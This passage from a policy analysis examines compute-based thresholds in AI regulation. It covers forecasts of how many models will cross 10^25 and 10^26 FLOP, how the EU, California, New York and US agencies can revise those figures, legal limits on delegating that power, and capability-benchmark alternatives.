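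A developer could also stay just below the compute trigger for years and keep improving its models. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about 0.3 units of capability a year when compute is held constant. At that rate, a developer that never exceeded 9 × 10^25 operations would need about two years to make a gain equal to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Given their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, it could take one to six years.

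### How many models will rise above it

The opposite drift comes mostly from larger budgets. Hardware gives about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler estimate at $70 million, would cost about $32 million three years later. But compute in the largest runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, far more than cheaper hardware can explain.

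In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

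| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each year adds more models above the fixed thresholds than the year before. The last column stays almost flat because its threshold rises with the largest training run.

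Several of the inputs are guesses. Kumar and Manning got the growth rate of 4.1 by averaging two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and giving the lower one three times the weight, a choice they call subjective. Their data cover only well-known models, so the medians are probably too low. They also found that their intervals would have contained the real counts for 2020 to 2023. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the model to data from the same years.

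The forecast also predates GPT-5. If more developers improve their models without larger training runs, the number of models above 10^26 will grow more slowly. Public evidence can't show whether this is happening, because the leading companies no longer publish their compute. Erben and colleagues' own projection for the EU's threshold ranged from 25 to 2,007 models for 2025 and 2026. Maldonado cites an Epoch projection of more than 200 models above the American threshold by 2030.

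### Who can change the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper computation is a reason to raise it, so the Commission has to decide which way to move it.

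Article 97 of the Act sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After it adopts the delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members and the Council needs a qualified majority. They can block the delegated act but not rewrite it, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

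A change would therefore take about four months from a finished draft, or seven with an extension, unless both institutions said early that they would not object. In seven months, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.9 if efficiency improves by 3× a year, and by 2.8 if it improves by 6×. The Commission could allow for this by building a margin into the new figure. The procedure is quick enough for yearly updates, but updating every six months would be a strain.

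California has a slower route. The Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and as of late November 2026 there was no confirmation that it had done so. The legislature would then have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. If an amendment followed the same timetable in 2027, the new threshold would apply from January 2028. Orrick notes that there is "no guarantee" the thresholds will keep pace.

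New York's new office does not have to publish its first report until January 2028, almost two years after the state adopted its current definition. If training becomes 6× more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 25-fold in that time. The legislature could change the definition sooner, but it would then no longer match California's, and matching it was a main purpose of the 2026 amendment. Illinois also uses California's definition, and Maldonado reports that a draft federal bill would too. As more laws share one figure, more legislatures have to act to keep it both current and uniform.

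Order 14110 came closest to the EU's arrangement, since it instructed the Department of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments, answer them, and wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. White House review adds several more months for economically important rules. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as Commerce did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China.

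| Route | Who decides | Who can stop it | Likely time | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission | Parliament or Council | Four to seven months from a finished draft | No |
| EU rebuttal or designation | Commission | EU courts | No deadline | No confirmed case |
| California amendment | Legislature | Governor, by veto | About a year from a recommendation | No |
| New York amendment | Legislature | Governor, by veto | 2028 or later if it waits for the office's report | No |
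| Rule under Order 14110 | Commerce | President or courts | Several months to several years | Commerce never changed the figure |

Regulators who have the power to update a threshold may still not update it well. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly to protect American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became useless, and *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years afterwards. Officials could easily change the number but took much longer to replace the measure.

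### Legal limits on delegation

The EU treaties allow a law to delegate to the Commission only the power to change its non-essential elements, and the legislature must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. Article 51(3) mentions the thresholds, so a move from 10^25 to 10^26 should be lawful. A formula that tied the threshold to the largest training run would probably also be lawful, since its purpose would be to reflect the state of the art. But the Commission could hardly use this power to remove the right of rebuttal or to replace the capability standard with a test of company revenue, because those are choices about whom the law is meant to cover.

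A US federal agency needs authority from Congress, and courts have become stricter in deciding whether it has that authority. *Legal Considerations* illustrates this with a law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to three horsepower. A trade association sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the statute unclear and the department's reading reasonable, so the rule at the time required it to accept that reading. The Supreme Court abolished this rule in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court would now decide for itself what "small" means, unless Congress had given the department the power to define it.

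Congress can avoid the problem by expressly authorising an agency to define "frontier model". But a power to revise a compute figure might not let the agency switch to a capability test when compute stops working as a trigger. A very broad power raises another difficulty, because the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. If an agency used a compute threshold for ten years and then added a capability test to cover a new kind of efficient model, developers could argue that Congress had never clearly authorised the test.

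The older ban on delegating legislative power matters less for now. Congress only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle," and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter test.

These doctrines limit federal agencies. State constitutions govern what a state legislature may delegate to its own agencies, so the federal doctrines do not explain why California's legislature kept control of the 10^26 figure.

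### Updating by exception

Rebuttal and designation let the Commission correct the EU's compute threshold for individual models without changing the number. Neither California nor New York can do this, and California dropped SB 1047's equivalent-performance test, which would have covered efficient models.

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that 48 new models will exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028 and that only 15 of them will be within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the providers of the other 33 all contested the presumption, the Commission would have to decide almost three cases a month while also looking for strong models below the threshold. It could manage this if most cases were obvious, but if many were close, raising the threshold would take less work.

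Designation also follows the frontier rather than a fixed level of danger. Suppose a model in 2029 matches the best models of 2025 but was trained with only 10^24 FLOP. It would not be among the most advanced models of its time, so the Commission could designate it only for an equivalent impact, such as a very large number of users. A legislature worried about a particular dangerous ability would need another rule, such as one based on direct tests for that ability.

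### Aiming for the ten or twenty most advanced models

Erben and colleagues think the Commission should raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP now and review it twice a year, so that it covers only the ten to twenty most advanced models. They reason that the authority can properly examine only a limited number of models, and that society gradually adapts to older ones. Because frontier compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to last six months should allow for compute to double. When dangerous abilities spread to smaller models, they favor using other tools first and lowering the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower threshold would also cover many obsolete models.

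Their advice rests partly on the premise that compute grows faster than efficiency. This holds if efficiency improves 3× a year, but not if it improves 6× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate. At that rate, developers could match last year's largest run with less compute than the threshold set for the current year. Erben and colleagues recognise that this could force regulators to lower the threshold. They also warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving the same base model through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this when they wrote, though GPT-5 shows that a better model can need less compute than an earlier one.

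Raising the threshold once would not keep the number of covered models at twenty for long. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will be above 10^26 by the end of 2026 and 47 a year later. The target of twenty is also questionable, because it reflects how many models an authority can handle. If forty models could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a rule designed to cover twenty would leave out half of them. Giving the AI Office a larger budget might be better than covering fewer models.

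Frequent reviews would make planning harder too, since training takes two to six months and a threshold could change during a run. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority publish the range it expects for future thresholds. They also acknowledge that companies could time their training runs or disclosures around a fixed review schedule. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could build expertise and respond quickly to breakthroughs. But this would give companies less warning, and they could still try to influence the assessments by timing their disclosures.

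### Tying the line to the largest run

A relative threshold would adjust without a new decision each time. The law could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. GPT-4.5 would be above it and GPT-4 far below. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover about 15 new models a year until 2028, which fits the number Erben and colleagues recommend.

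A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep up with growing compute budgets, but it would rise while the compute needed for a given capability fell. If the largest run grows by 4.5× a year and efficiency by 3×, the threshold would be about 20 times higher after two years, at 10^27 FLOP. A developer could then match Grok 4 with about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly one-eighteenth of the threshold.

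A threshold set relative to the largest training run also depends on a figure that the developer may keep secret. Erben and colleagues worry that leading laboratories would disclose or withhold information to move the threshold. One company could raise the threshold to 10^27 operations, and so exempt many others, by announcing a run of 10^28, even if the model turned out badly. Using the long-term trend in frontier compute instead of the largest run, or fixing the threshold for a few months at a time, would reduce this risk. With the three-month period that Kumar and Manning use as an illustration, a developer would know the threshold before starting a short run but would have to guess it for a six-month run.

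### Measuring capability instead

A capability test avoids both drifts because it measures a model's performance regardless of how much compute produced it. Hobbhahn and colleagues sketched a possible test for the EU. They collected scores for more than 30 models on four tests and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. To score a model, the authority would express each test result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiply it by its weight in the table, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

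| Test | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

For example, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as the reference model. A model that gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on each of GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 90% on HumanEval would score 1.14 and count as having high-impact capabilities. A model that gets 65%, 45%, 45% and 85% on the same benchmarks would score 0.63 and would not count as having them.

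Which models pass the test over time depends on the reference model. If it remained GPT-4o, more and more models would pass, including cheap ones far behind the frontier. If the authority replaced it regularly, the test would keep up with the frontier, as the AI Act's definition does. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend setting new thresholds every six months, along with new tests where needed. They leave the choice of reference model to the authority because it involves law, policy and risk as much as measurement.

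The tests quickly become too easy for the best models. Their proposal treats a test as too easy once the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum, and they already suspected in May 2025 that HumanEval had reached this point. A compute threshold can stay in place for years, even if it becomes less useful, while a capability score stops distinguishing the best models once they all approach full marks. They suggest adding tests of agents, which stay useful for longer but cost more to run and are harder to standardise.

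A single score can also hide the abilities that matter most. Ho and colleagues found that their one-number scale predicts most results well but underestimates how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 does on a software engineering test. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would care more about that result than about the average. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that a score reflects only the abilities its tests cover, so programming tests, for example, would not help assess a model's abilities in biology. They also accept that the statistical pattern behind the weights can change as new models and tests appear.

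A model cannot be tested before it exists, so a capability score could replace the compute threshold only for duties that begin at release, such as publishing a report. It would therefore work best as an addition to a compute threshold. The EU can add one by delegated act, since Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. California and New York would have to amend their own laws before they could use that definition.
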